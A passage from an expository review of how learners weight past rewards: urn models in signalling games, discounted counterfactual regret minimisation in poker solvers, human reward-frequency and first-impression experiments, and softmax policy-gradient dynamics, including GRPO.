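The failed runs with three states approached a success rate of about 2/3, and those with four states approached about 3/4, as expected if a single pair of states shared a term. With eight states, 54.8% of the runs had success rates between 75% and 87.5%, 4.5% were between 62.5% and 75%, and one run was lower still. These bands fit patterns with seven, six and five groups. Together they make up 59.4% of the runs, so the failure rate for eight states seems to count every run below 87.5% rather than 80%. By that count, most of the failures are mild, since most failed runs come close to succeeding in seven plays out of eight, while random guessing would succeed in one out of eight.

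Punishing failure helps a lot. In another version of the eight-state game, the players added two balls after a success and removed one after a failure. The share of runs with success rates of 87.5% or more rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. A shared term is vulnerable to punishment when the receiver's answers to it are uneven. If the receiver answers term 1 with act 1 in a fraction $p$ of cases, then using term 1 in state 2 changes the sender's count for it by

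$$2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p$$

on average. This is negative when $p$ is above 2/3, so the sender gradually gives up the term in state 2 and becomes free to find another. Without punishment, the same count can only grow.

Barrett and Zollman mention in a footnote that the players also fail much less often if their initial propensities are small compared with the rewards. They attribute this to rapid exploration at the start, which might work as follows. If the urns start almost empty, then after one success with state 1, term 1 and act 1, nearly all the balls in the receiver's urn for term 1 are for act 1. The sender then gets no reward for using term 1 in state 2 and keeps trying other terms until an unused one succeeds. In Pólya's urn, small initial propensities make the final outcome depend more on the first few draws. They may do the same here, but the early accidents mostly select one of the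 six perfect codes, which are all equally good for the players.

### Three ways to forget

Barrett and Zollman then tested three rules that discard old experience. All three did better than the equal-weight rule in at least some settings, but each also changes something other than the weight given to past rewards.

The first rule comes from Bereby-Meyer and Erev (1998), who designed it to match human behaviour. Each time a player uses an urn, the old scores in it shrink by a small fraction, a form of forgetting. The player also compares each reward with a running average of past rewards, so a payoff below that average counts as a loss. With three equally likely states and scores shrinking by 0.1% per use, only 0.3% of runs had success rates below 80%, compared with 9.6% under the equal-weight rule. Forgetting may not explain the whole difference, because the running average also makes failure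 a punishment. The rule can also credit part of each reward to the options the player didn't choose. When it credited a fifth of the reward this way, average success fell from 99.5% to 82.2%.

Barrett and Zollman ran a better test of forgetting, changing only the rule's fading rate. They used a harder game, in which one state occurs 80% of the time and the other two 10% each.

| Fading per use | Runs below 93% success | Average success |
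|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36.4% | 94.4% |
| 1% | 0% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 0% | 96.4% |
| 30% | 0% | 93.7% |

Faster fading got rid of the poor codes, but it also lowered the best success rate the players could reach. Players who faded 30% of their scores kept making mistakes because they forgot even a good code between uses, and their average was just above 93%.

The second rule, smoothed reinforcement, replaces the sum with a fading average and proportional choice with softmax. A failure now lowers the score of the option that led to it. The results depend on the step size $\delta$ and on a factor $\lambda$ that multiplies the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. With $\lambda = 5$, no run came close to a perfect code at any step size, because the players kept choosing too randomly. With $\lambda = 10$, the share of runs that reached a nearly perfect code was 51.1% at $\delta =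 0.001$ and 97.6% at $\delta = 0.1$. With $\lambda = 25$ and $\delta = 0.99$, every run reached one. But these runs lasted only 10,000 plays. At $\delta = 0.001$, a score needs about 700 uses to cover half the distance to its final value, and each state came up only about 3,300 times, so some runs that fell short may still have been learning.

A player who follows the third rule, win-stay/lose-randomise, remembers only the latest choice for each state or term, repeats it after a success and picks at random after a failure. Barrett and Zollman prove that two such players reach a perfect code with probability 1, for any number of states and even if some states are rare. Players with a perfect code never fail, so they never change it. From any other pattern, some sequence of failures and lucky random choices leads to a perfect code. The sender can first move states that share a term onto unused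 terms, one at a time, and the receiver can then correct the acts. The players keep getting new chances at such a sequence, so they eventually complete one. The proof gives no limit on how long this takes, and it assumes that nobody makes an error. A single misheard term can make both players abandon a working habit, which causes further failures. The other two rules are less sensitive to errors because they keep more of the past.

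The best evidence on the plain fading sum, with nothing else changed, comes from a different game. Freeborn (2023), in *Efficiency and fairness trade-offs in two player bargaining games*, simulated two players who repeatedly demand shares of a resource worth 1. Each player gets what it demanded unless the demands add up to more than 1, in which case neither gets anything. The players invent new demands at random, less and less often as their total scores grow. With equal weighting, they collected 78% of the resource on average over 10,000 plays. When the scores faded by about 0.2% to 0.3% per play, they collected 88%. At 2.4% per play, they collected only 48%, because they forgot their demands almost as fast as they learned them. Freeborn found the same rise and fall with several other ways of forgetting. One of them, in which players forget demands at random regardless of how well established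 they are, raised the total to 90% but made the split between the players less equal.

### Scoring actions by regret

Programs that play poker also learn from a running total, although they add up regrets instead of rewards. The regret for an action in one round is the amount by which it would have done better than the player's actual mixture of actions. Let $v^t(a)$ be the payoff of action $a$ in round $t$ and $v^t$ the average payoff of the mixture. After $T$ rounds, the total regret is

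$$R^T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(v^t(a) - v^t\right).$$

In regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, the player chooses only among actions with positive total regret, each with probability proportional to that total. If no total is positive, the poker programs choose all actions with equal probability.

This resembles the Roth–Erev rule in its equal weighting and proportional choice, but the program calculates what every action would have earned, including those it did not play. Each action's total therefore covers the same number of rounds, so dividing the totals by $T$ to get averages would leave the probabilities unchanged. Neglected actions also keep gaining or losing regret, so letting old regrets fade doesn't create the traps that it creates for an urn learner, who learns about an option only by choosing it.

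Poker adds hidden cards and a long sequence of decisions. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, applies regret matching separately at every decision point. Each decision point groups all the situations that a player can't tell apart. The program repeatedly goes through the tree of possible deals and bets, updating the regrets on each pass, or iteration. To value an action, it weights each hidden possibility by how likely chance and the opponent are to bring it about.

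In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average of the strategies from all iterations approaches a Nash equilibrium, though the last iteration's strategy may not. A variant called CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero after each iteration. It gives later iterations more weight in the average strategy but still adds each iteration's regrets at equal weight. Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ in 2015 to essentially solve a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes.

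### One disastrous action

*Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) shows how weighting all iterations equally can slow learning. In its example, a player has three actions with payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. On the first iteration the player has no regrets yet and chooses each action with probability 1/3, for an average payoff of −333,333. The regret for each action is how much better it would have done than that average, so the first two actions have regrets of 333,333 and 333,334. On the next iteration the player therefore chooses between them almost evenly. Under equal weighting, it takes 471,407 iterations before the player always chooses the action with a payoff of 1.

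A short calculation explains this number. Let $a$ be the regret of the action that pays 0 and $b$ the regret of the action that pays 1. The player chooses the better action with probability $b/(a+b)$, so in each iteration

$$a \text{ falls by } \frac{b}{a+b}, \qquad b \text{ rises by } \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The gap $b - a$ grows by exactly 1 per iteration, and $a^2 + b^2$ stays almost constant. So when $a$ reaches zero, $b$ is about $\sqrt2 \times 333{,}333$, or roughly 471,400. The gap then equals $b$, so reaching this point takes about 471,400 iterations. A mistake that lost ten times as much would take ten times as long to outweigh.

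Brown and Sandholm's first remedy, linear CFR, weights iteration $t$ by $t$. After $T$ iterations, the first one accounts for only $2/(T^2+T)$ of the total weight instead of $1/T$. In the example, the gap now grows by $t$ in iteration $t$, so it is about $T^2/2$ after $T$ iterations and reaches 471,400 after about 970. A mistake ten times as large would take only about three times as long to overcome.

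Their second remedy, discounted CFR, treats positive and negative regrets differently. After each iteration $t$, the version they recommend multiplies positive regrets by $t^{1.5}/(t^{1.5}+1)$ and halves negative regrets. The factor for positive regrets approaches 1 so quickly that the first iteration permanently keeps about 11% of its original weight (the product of all the factors). By the same calculation as before, the player in the example would need about 52,000 iterations, far more than with linear CFR.

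Even so, discounted CFR did better overall. Brown and Sandholm tested the methods on four late stages of no-limit poker hands and on a small card game called Goofspiel. Linear CFR did much better than CFR+ in two of the poker tests, where the pot held $500 but a player could lose up to $20,000. It did poorly in Goofspiel, which probably has no terrible moves, and in very long runs it seemed to fall behind CFR+. Discounted CFR was essentially equal to CFR+ in Goofspiel and beat it in every other test, usually by a factor of two or three. Combining linear weighting with the reset of negative regrets worked worse than either change alone. The example therefore explains well why old regrets can do harm, but it is a poor guide to how quickly to discount them.

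Discounting has remained standard in later work. *Minimizing Weighted Counterfactual Regret with Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2024) also describes it as most helpful in games where some actions are very serious mistakes. *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules* (2024) reviews methods in which a second learning program sets the strength of discounting during the calculation. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) builds on both discounting and a method by Farina, Kroer and Sandholm that predicts the next regrets. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) adapts discounted CFR to run in parallel.

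### Old regrets in games of common interest

Regret matching can also stall when the players want the same thing, as they do in the signalling game. In *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to negative regrets. Suppose a player has a total regret of $-R$ for action 1 and $R$ for action 2, and the payoff for action 1 becomes 1 higher than the payoff for action 2. The player keeps choosing action 2 until the regret for action 1 rises to zero, which takes $R$ rounds. If the player had reset negative regrets to zero, as in CFR+, the switch would begin at once.

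Anagnostides and colleagues construct two-player games of common interest in which such delays build on each other. Each new stage of learning begins only after a useful action has recovered from a negative total, and these totals grow from stage to stage. The number of rounds needed to get close to a Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of actions, even if the players start by choosing at random. With the reset, the number of rounds needed to come within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium grows at most like $1/\epsilon^4$. If the regrets also fade by a fixed fraction per round, this bound improves to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about four instead of sixteen. Both bounds are worst-case guarantees, and the undiscounted method may be faster than its bound. They concern the time to reach some equilibrium, which need not be the best one and could be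 one with partial pooling.

### When the last strategy matters

CFR programs use the average strategy, so it matters little if the current strategy keeps changing. Using the final strategy of a training run instead requires "last-iterate convergence", meaning that the current strategy itself approaches an equilibrium. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that such convergence can take arbitrarily long for a family of popular algorithms with a long memory, even in a game with two actions per player.

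The family includes optimistic multiplicative weights update. A player using it adds up all past losses of each action at equal weight, counts the latest loss twice as a guess about the next one, and converts the totals into probabilities with softmax. In the game that Cai and colleagues use, the row player loses the following amounts, which the column player wins:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
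| Row 1 | $\frac12 + \delta$ | $\frac12$ |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

Here $\delta$ is a small positive number. For $\delta = 0.01$, the row player should choose row 1 about 99% of the time at equilibrium, and the column player should choose column 1 about 49.5% of the time.

Both players start by choosing each option 50% of the time. Column 2 does better at first, so the column player moves towards it, and the row player responds by moving almost entirely to row 1. Once the row player chooses row 1 more than 99% of the time, column 1 becomes the better column, by at most $\delta$ per round. The column player therefore needs on the order of $1/\delta$ rounds to drift back to the equilibrium. Row 1 remains the better row throughout, and its lead in the row player's totals grows to the order of $1/\delta$.

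As the column player begins to pass the equilibrium, the row player should start using row 2 a little more. But the old lead must first cancel out, which takes on the order of another $1/\delta$ rounds, and meanwhile the column player moves well past the equilibrium. The players then repeat the cycle, in loops that slowly get smaller.

Cai and colleagues measure distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain if each switched to a best response to the other. They prove that the gap exceeds a fixed positive constant at some round later than a constant times $1/\delta$. Since $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, no bound on the gap that depends only on the number of actions and the number of rounds can shrink to zero.

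The theorem doesn't apply to averaged strategies. Under optimistic multiplicative weights update, the players' average strategies over $T$ rounds still come within an amount proportional to $1/T$ of an equilibrium. The theorem also doesn't rule out that the last strategy eventually converges to an equilibrium. It does in any given game, but the time it takes depends on the details of the payoffs. The proof covers only fixed step sizes, but Cai and colleagues expect shrinking steps to have the same problem, and their simulations with adaptive steps support this.

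A comparison with optimistic gradient descent-ascent shows that memory is responsible. In this algorithm, each player starts from the current probabilities, takes a step towards the action that has been doing better, and cuts off whatever would take a probability above 1 or below 0. The player keeps no record of this excess, so an action whose probability is already 1 can't build up a large lead. The final strategy's duality gap then shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, with a constant that depends only on the size of the game. A version that keeps the full total of losses and cuts off the excess only when turning that total into probabilities belongs to the slow family. The player can therefore respond in time without gradually discounting old losses, as long as it discards the excess, much as CFR+ discards negative regrets.

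### Bad habits that renew themselves

The poker player in Brown and Sandholm's example and the signallers with a shared term both suffer from their early history, but more training helps only the poker player. Every iteration after the first gives the poker player more evidence against the poor action, although equal weighting makes that evidence slow to take effect. The first iteration's influence therefore fades slowly, and any weighting that shrinks that iteration's share sooner will speed this up.

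Players in partial pooling still succeed in two plays out of three, so they keep earning new rewards for the same habits, and letting the old rewards fade doesn't remove the cause. Barrett and Zollman suggest that forgetting helps by keeping the players' choices random for longer, which gives them more chances to find a better code. This would also explain why they found that forgetting did harm in the uneven game, since the same randomness disturbs a good code.

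Erasing a learner's memory and letting it start again would show the difference between the two problems. If the poker player erased all regrets after the first iteration and then tried only the two sensible actions, it would settle on the better one almost immediately. If only the sender in the signalling game forgot everything, the receiver would still answer term 1 with acts 1 and 2 and the other terms with act 3. Term 1 would again be the only one that works in states 1 and 2, so the sender would learn the same poor code. The same happens if only the receiver forgets. To escape it, both players would have to forget at the same time, and under the equal-weight rule they would still have about a one in ten chance of ending up with another shared term.

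## People choosing between options with different reward histories

Psychologists have to infer people's learning rules from their choices, whereas urn learners and poker programs follow rules that somebody wrote down. An ordinary bandit task makes this inference hard. People soon pick the better option more often, so it has both the higher total reward and the higher average reward, and either would explain why they keep picking it. To separate the two, an experimenter has to control how often each option comes up.

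Worthy and colleagues studied how 33 students at Texas A&M University chose between options with different reward histories. On each of 150 training trials, a student saw one of two pairs of options, chose one option and received a reward of 1 or 0. In the first pair, option A gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.65 and B with probability 0.35. In the second pair, C did so with probability 0.75 and D with probability 0.25. The first pair appeared on 100 trials and the second on 50. The students then chose between options from different pairs, including between A and C.

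The students picked A on 72% of the training trials with the first pair and C on 70% with the second. Those rates imply roughly the following totals.

| Option | Chance of a reward | Choices in training | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 72 | 47 |
| B | 0.35 | 28 | 10 |
| C | 0.75 | 35 | 26 |
| D | 0.25 | 15 | 4 |

C has the best average, but A has by far the largest total, so an averaging learner should prefer C and a summing learner should prefer A. Worthy and colleagues simulated both kinds of learner over a wide range of settings. The delta rule, which keeps a fading average, chose C over A in 50% to 75% of tests. The decay rule, which keeps a fading sum, chose C over A in about 15% to 55%.

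The students chose C only 40% of the time and A the other 60%. Individuals varied, with 30% choosing A on more than 70% of these trials and 15% choosing C that often. *Learning reward frequency over reward probability* (Don, Otto and colleagues, 2019) used the same probabilities and two-to-one schedule, and most participants again preferred A. Inattention probably doesn't explain this preference, because in *The Rational Irrational*, a 2025 preprint, the participants who had learned most accurately in training showed the stronger bias towards the more frequent option.

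### Reward totals don't explain every choice

The other test pairs fit less well. The table compares the students' choices with those a learner would make at the end of training if it chose in proportion to either its averages or its totals.

| Choice | Proportional to averages | Proportional to totals | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 46% | 64% | 60% |
| B over C | 32% | 27% | 57% |
| A over D | 72% | 93% | 78% |
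| B over D | 58% | 72% | 67% |

The second row is a problem for both rules. The students picked B over C more than half the time, although B had a lower average and a much lower total, and they had chosen it less often in training. They also got feedback during the test trials, which should have shown them that C gave a reward twice as often as B.

The only thing in B's favour is that it had appeared on twice as many trials. In all four rows, the students preferred the option they had seen more often, so some of A's advantage over C may come from familiarity rather than from its total reward. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since A did better than B against both C and D although the students had seen A and B equally often. People seem to prefer options they have seen more often, and they probably also respond to the number of past rewards.

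### Why forgetting doesn't remove the pull of frequency

Worthy and colleagues also fitted both rules to each student's choices, trial by trial, and compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC measures how badly a model predicts the choices and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower is better. The average BIC was 275 for the decay rule and 308 for the delta rule, and the decay rule fitted 28 of the 33 students better. Part of that advantage may be unrelated to A and C, because the decay rule also predicts that people will repeat their recent choices, which they often do.

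The decay rule forgets, and quickly. In the fitted models, scores kept on average 85% of their value from one trial to the next, so a reward lost half its weight in four or five trials. It may seem odd that such a learner would care about how often it had met an option over 150 trials. But a fading sum levels off, and the level depends on how often the option comes up. If an option appears on a fraction $f$ of trials, the person then chooses it with probability $c$, and it pays 1 with probability $p$, its score settles around

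$$\frac{f\,c\,p}{1-\varphi},$$

where $\varphi$ is the fraction of the score that survives each trial. With $\varphi = 0.85$, this gives about 2.1 for A and 1.2 for C. An equal-weight sum after $T$ trials would instead be about $f\,c\,p\,T$. Both formulas contain $f$ and $c$, and A's score is 1.8 times C's in both. A fading average settles around $p$, however often the option appears.

A learner that sums rewards therefore favors frequent options even if it doesn't weight old and new rewards equally. When it forgets old rewards, a frequent option still keeps its advantage as long as it stays frequent. In this experiment, the schedule fixed $f$. Outside the laboratory, people often choose which options they keep encountering. When they do, a summing learner's preference reinforces itself, as in the urn models.

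It is less certain whether people forget at all in this task. Cornwall, Don and Worthy (2019), in *Frequency Effects in Decision-Making are Predicted by Dirichlet Probability Distribution Models*, ran it with 50 students and no feedback in the test phase. They added a model that only counts how many times each option has been rewarded. The model uses the counts to define a probability distribution, draws a set of choice probabilities from it, and chooses according to them. On average, it chooses options in proportion to their counts, as the Roth–Erev rule does with rewards of 1, although for this task Cornwall and colleagues also let the strength of the preference vary. They tested the counting model with and without forgetting.

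| Model | Average BIC | Participants it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Fading average (delta rule) | 296.2 | 26% |
| Fading sum (decay rule) | 279.7 | 16% |
| Count without forgetting | 282.8 | 44% |
| Count with forgetting | 280.5 | 14% |

The fading sum has the best average, but the count without forgetting fits the most people. The count also has one parameter fewer than the others, which lowers its penalty by about 5.5 points per person. The fitted rates of forgetting are inconclusive too, because the decay rule's scores kept 85% of their value per trial in the 2018 fits and only 18% in the 2019 fits. Cornwall and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two papers' results agree much better on summing. Three of the four models in the table add up rewards in some way, and one of these three is the best fit for 74% of the participants. The other quarter look more like averagers.

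Forgetting has clearer support in the Soochow gambling task, which Cornwall and colleagues gave to 58 other students. One option pays 200 four times in a row and then loses 1,050, while another loses 200 four times and then pays 1,050. The students at first favoured the options with frequent gains, then gradually moved towards the ones that made money overall. A learner that counts gains or soon forgets the large loss might keep choosing the first option, but one that added up all the amounts at equal weight would soon leave it, since every five picks bring a net loss of 250. Adding forgetting to the counting model improved its average BIC in this task from 282.9 to 267.8. It made the fit worse in the better-known Iowa gambling task, however, so how much people appear to forget depends on the task.

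### First impressions that last a hundred choices

A single early outcome can also affect people's choices for a long time. Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein (2013), in *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning*, measured this effect in more than 200,000 choices that Erev and colleagues had collected from 200 students at the Technion in Israel. Each student played 12 games of 100 choices between two unmarked buttons. The safe button always paid the same amount. The risky button randomly paid either a high or a low amount, and its average payoff was close to the safe one. Students saw only the payoff of the button they pressed.

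Luck alone decides whether a player's first press of the risky button pays the high or the low amount, so comparing the two groups of players within the same game is like comparing copies of a learner that differ only by chance. Players whose first risky press paid the high amount chose the risky button on 47% of later trials, compared with 31% for players whose first risky press paid the low amount. The gap remained at the hundredth choice, where its 95% confidence interval ran from about 6 to 22 percentage points.

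A standard fading average doesn't reproduce this. Shteingart and colleagues fitted one to each student, with an adjustable starting value, and simulated the same games. The simulated players chose the risky button 40% of the time whatever their first outcome, and the gap was no longer detectable from the thirteenth choice on. The model fails because the students showed a large initial change that faded slowly, and a single step size $\alpha$ can't produce both. If $\alpha$ is large, the first outcome changes behaviour a lot but later outcomes soon replace it. If $\alpha$ is small, the first outcome has a lasting effect, but that effect is weak from the start.

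Shteingart and colleagues explain this with a small change to the rule. A player gives every option an infinite starting value, so untried options always look attractive. The first reward from an option replaces that value completely, which amounts to a step size of 1, and later rewards move the estimate by the usual fraction $\alpha$. Simulated players with this rule chose the risky button 47% of the time after a high first payoff and 32% after a low one, almost the same rates as the students, and the gap again lasted to the hundredth choice.

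The students' opening choices also fit the rule. In 84% of games, the second choice differed from the first. Even students who had just received the high payoff from the risky button usually tried the safe one next. On the third choice, students switched only 42% of the time. The rule isn't exactly right. It predicts that the first payoff has no effect on the second choice, but students who got the high payoff were somewhat more likely to stay with the same button (21% against 14%).

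Much of the lasting effect comes from avoidance rather than memory. A player who starts with a low payoff presses the risky button less and gets fewer chances to correct the impression. Similarly, the gambler in Pemantle's example abandons the better arm after a run of bad luck. When Shteingart and colleagues simulated players who also saw what the other button would have paid, the gap between the groups shrank from about 16 points to 5.

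The experiment's hundred choices are too few to show whether the effect would ever disappear. Under the resetting rule, it should eventually wear off. In Hogarth and Einhorn's model of how people update beliefs, the weight of the first piece of evidence never decays, so the effect would be permanent. Because the payoffs were equal, the two groups also had no incentive to converge on the same choice. In simulations with unequal payoffs, the effect was smaller but still substantial.

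### How early and recent rewards can both count for more

Much other evidence indicates that people overweight recent outcomes. When Worthy and colleagues fitted a delta-rule model to people's choices, the average step size was 0.30, which gives the last three rewards from an option about two-thirds of the total weight. The payoff probabilities in that experiment never changed, so a learner would have done better to weight all the rewards equally.

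Psychologists have also used recency to explain why people who learn from experience behave as if rare events were even rarer than they are. If a button pays the high amount 10% of the time, the last five outcomes will include no high payoff in 59% of cases, so a person who relies on them will usually undervalue the button. In the Technion data, students chose the risky button on 50% of trials when its high payoff was common and on 27% when it was rare, although its average payoff matched the safe button's in both cases.

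First impressions are another possible explanation for the neglect of rare events, because the first press of a button that rarely pays well usually disappoints. Shteingart and colleagues estimate that this could account for about 14 of the 23 percentage points. But their standard fading average produced a gap of 22 points without any first-impression effect. The neglect of rare events is therefore weak evidence for either explanation, and the case for first impressions depends on the direct comparison of players with lucky and unlucky starts.

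The resetting rule produces both a recency effect and a strong first impression. The first reward replaces the starting value, so after $n$ choices of an option it has a weight of $(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and ten choices, the first reward counts for 13% of the estimate and the second for 3%, and the weights then rise to 20% for the latest. After twenty choices, the first reward counts for only about 1%. However, $n$ counts choices of that option rather than trials, so a bad first impression can last a long time if the person rarely picks the option again.

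An ordinary average can't produce this pattern. Shteingart and colleagues also tried step sizes that shrink gradually as a power of the number of choices made, a family that includes the ordinary average. Models with these step sizes fitted the choices less well and didn't reproduce the effect of the first outcome.

### What simple scores miss

All of these models compress the past into one number per option. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) tested how much information this compression leaves out. They had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted between 1 and 100 points. They then fitted models to the choices of most participants and measured how often each model correctly predicted the choices of participants left out of the fitting, where random guessing would be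 right 25% of the time.

| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Best standard score-updating rule | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with any update formula | 60.8% |
| Update can also depend on the other options' scores | 65.4% |
| Update can also depend on a separate memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent neural network | 68.3% |

The result in the second row counts most against simple rules. Eckstein and colleagues trained a neural network to learn how an option's old score and its latest reward should combine into a new score. It learned nearly the same linear formula as the standard rule and predicted no better. A fading sum also fits this structure, because its new score depends only on the old score and the reward, and the scores of unchosen options shrink at a fixed rate. Replacing averages with sums would therefore not have closed the gap.

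When an option had just paid, say, 60 points, people were more likely to choose it again if its previous payoff had been lower than if it had been higher, as though they expected the trend to continue. A running sum or average predicts the opposite, because a higher earlier payoff raises the option's score. The model with a separate memory reproduced the human pattern. Some parts of its memory followed the last few rewards and others followed the whole history, and together they changed how strongly the model responded to each new reward.

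The comparison is limited because payoffs in this task kept drifting, which makes recent rewards more informative than they were for the students choosing between A and C. All four options were also available on every trial, so the task doesn't test what happens when one appears more often. Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to everybody, and they acknowledge that some of the flexible models' advantage may come from capturing differences between people.

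The main behavioural findings still hold because they don't depend on any model. People did prefer A to C, and players with a lucky first press did choose the risky button more often a hundred choices later. The evidence against pure averaging also holds, since a memory that keeps only each option's average reward would not produce a preference for A. But the success of the decay rule no longer shows that people keep a fading total in memory, because a richer memory might produce the same preference. Resetting is also now only one of several possible explanations of first impressions. The fitted rates of forgetting are the least secure, since a single rate has to describe both memories that last a few trials and memories that last the whole task.

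## Policy gradient on a handful of actions

Many reinforcement learning programs use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of estimating what each action is worth. The learner tries an action, compares the reward with the average it has been getting, and makes the action more likely if the reward was above average and less likely if it was below. In a large neural network, each adjustment changes millions of weights. With only a few actions and one adjustable number for each, one can calculate exactly how an early lead for one action affects later learning.

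### The update for each action

Let each action $i$ have an adjustable score $z_i$, called its logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

If action $i$ pays $r_i$ on average, the policy earns $\bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$ per choice. Raising $z_i$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ raises $p_i$ by $\epsilon\,p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other $p_j$ by $\epsilon\,p_i p_j$, so $\bar r$ changes by $\epsilon\,p_i(r_i - \bar r)$. The policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to its effect on $\bar r$:

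$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\, p_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size, and $r_i - \bar r$ is the action's advantage. In practice $r_i$ is unknown, so the learner estimates the update from the actions it samples. It samples action $i$ with probability $p_i$, so the average update includes the factor $p_i$.

Each logit equals its starting value plus the undiscounted sum of its past updates, so in that sense the rule uses cumulative weighting. But the learner adds up advantages rather than rewards. A positive reward below the current average therefore lowers the action's logit, whereas under the Roth–Erev rule any positive reward raises the action's propensity. Adding the same bonus to every reward leaves the average update unchanged, but it greatly slows learning under the Roth–Erev rule. Updates shrink late in training because the advantages approach zero, whereas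 a Roth–Erev learner slows down because its total propensity has grown.

### How a lead between equally good actions grows

Suppose a learner has three actions with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. The first two give a reward of 1 and the third gives 0. The average reward is 0.15, so the first two actions each have an advantage of 0.85. The first logit rises by $0.085\eta$ and the second by $0.0425\eta$, because the learner samples the first action twice as often. Adding to a logit multiplies the action's odds, so the ratio of the first action's probability to the second's rises above 2:1.

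To see by how much, look at the reciprocals $v_i = e^{-z_i}$. With very small steps, each one changes at the rate

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = -e^{-z_i}\,p_i\,(r_i - \bar r) = -\frac{r_i - \bar r}{Z},$$

where one unit of $t$ corresponds to $1/\eta$ updates. The action's own probability has cancelled out. Two actions with the same reward therefore have reciprocals that change at the same rate, and the difference between them stays constant.

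If the logits start at values that make $Z = 1$, the reciprocals are initially $1/p_i$, or 10, 20 and 1.18. The first two always differ by 10. The sum of the logits is also constant, because their updates add up to zero, so the product of the reciprocals stays at about 235. When the first reciprocal has fallen to 1.107, the second is 11.107 and the third is about 19.1. The probabilities are then 86.4%, 8.6% and 5.0%, so the success rate is 95% and the first action's lead over the second has grown from 2:1 to 10:1.

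| Success rate | First good action | Second good action | Ratio | Updates needed at $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 5% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 38% | 12% | 3.2 | 57 |
| 80% | 67% | 13% | 5.2 | 95 |
| 95% | 86% | 9% | 10.0 | 200 |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 21.5 | 640 |

The second action's probability rises at first, while both good actions take probability from the bad one. It then falls, although the action still earns the full reward. As the third action's probability goes to zero, its reciprocal grows without limit. The product of the reciprocals is fixed and the second can't fall below 10, so the first must shrink to zero. The first action therefore ends up with all of the probability.

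Equally bad actions instead approach equal probability. The reciprocals of their probabilities also keep a fixed difference, but both keep growing, so the difference becomes smaller relative to them. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive both patterns for an idealised version of GRPO, a policy-gradient method for language models. The correct type of answer that starts out most likely takes over, and the wrong answers become equally likely among themselves.

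Under the Roth–Erev rule, the ratio between the two good actions would stay at 2:1 on average, as in Pólya's urn. The first action would collect twice as much new reward but would already have twice the propensity, so both propensities would grow by the same percentage. With softmax, however, an action that gets twice the update grows by twice the percentage.

A variant called the natural policy gradient removes this effect by cancelling the factor $p_i$ in the logit's average update. The policy then follows the replicator dynamics, which is also the averaged equation for the urn, and the probabilities of equally good actions keep their original ratio.

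### Why the best action wins in the end

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) use the same reciprocals to prove a general result in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. Their learner is a mixture of fixed policies, like a language model that answers sometimes as one character and sometimes as another. Training changes only how likely each policy is, so each policy is equivalent to an action whose reward is the policy's average reward. They show that the probability of every suboptimal action goes to zero, and that among equally good best actions, any initial lead in probability keeps growing.

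The second claim follows from the constant difference between the reciprocals of the two probabilities. If the reciprocal is $v$ for the leader and $v + c$ for the other action, the leader is $1 + c/v$ times as probable as the other, and this ratio rises as $v$ falls.

The proof of the first claim compares a best action with one whose reward is lower by $d$. The gap between the reciprocals of their probabilities grows at the rate $d/Z$, so if the running total of $1/Z$ grows without limit, the gap does too. The best action's reciprocal never rises, because its advantage is never negative. The worse action's reciprocal therefore goes to infinity, and its probability goes to zero.

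It remains to show that the total of $1/Z$ can't level off. Suppose it did, so that every reciprocal settled at some limit. If all the limits were above zero, every action would keep a positive probability while the logits stopped moving. That would require every advantage to be zero, which is impossible because the actions have different rewards. So at least one reciprocal must shrink to zero. Among the actions whose reciprocals shrink to zero, Barzdukas and colleagues take the one with the lowest reward. They show that its reciprocal, the smallest of them all, can't shrink faster than in proportion to $1/t$. Then $Z$ grows at most in proportion to $t$, and the total of $1/Z$ grows at least like $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$, which has no limit. This contradicts the assumption. The Roth–Erev learner never abandons an option for good because the same series has no limit.

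Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how several equally good actions share the probability in the long run. The best action that started out most likely ends up with all of it, unless there was an exact tie at the start. As in the example, this follows from the constant sum of the logits. The reciprocals of the worse actions go to infinity, so the reciprocal of at least one best action must go to zero. Since the differences between the best actions' reciprocals stay constant, this can only happen for the one that started out most likely.

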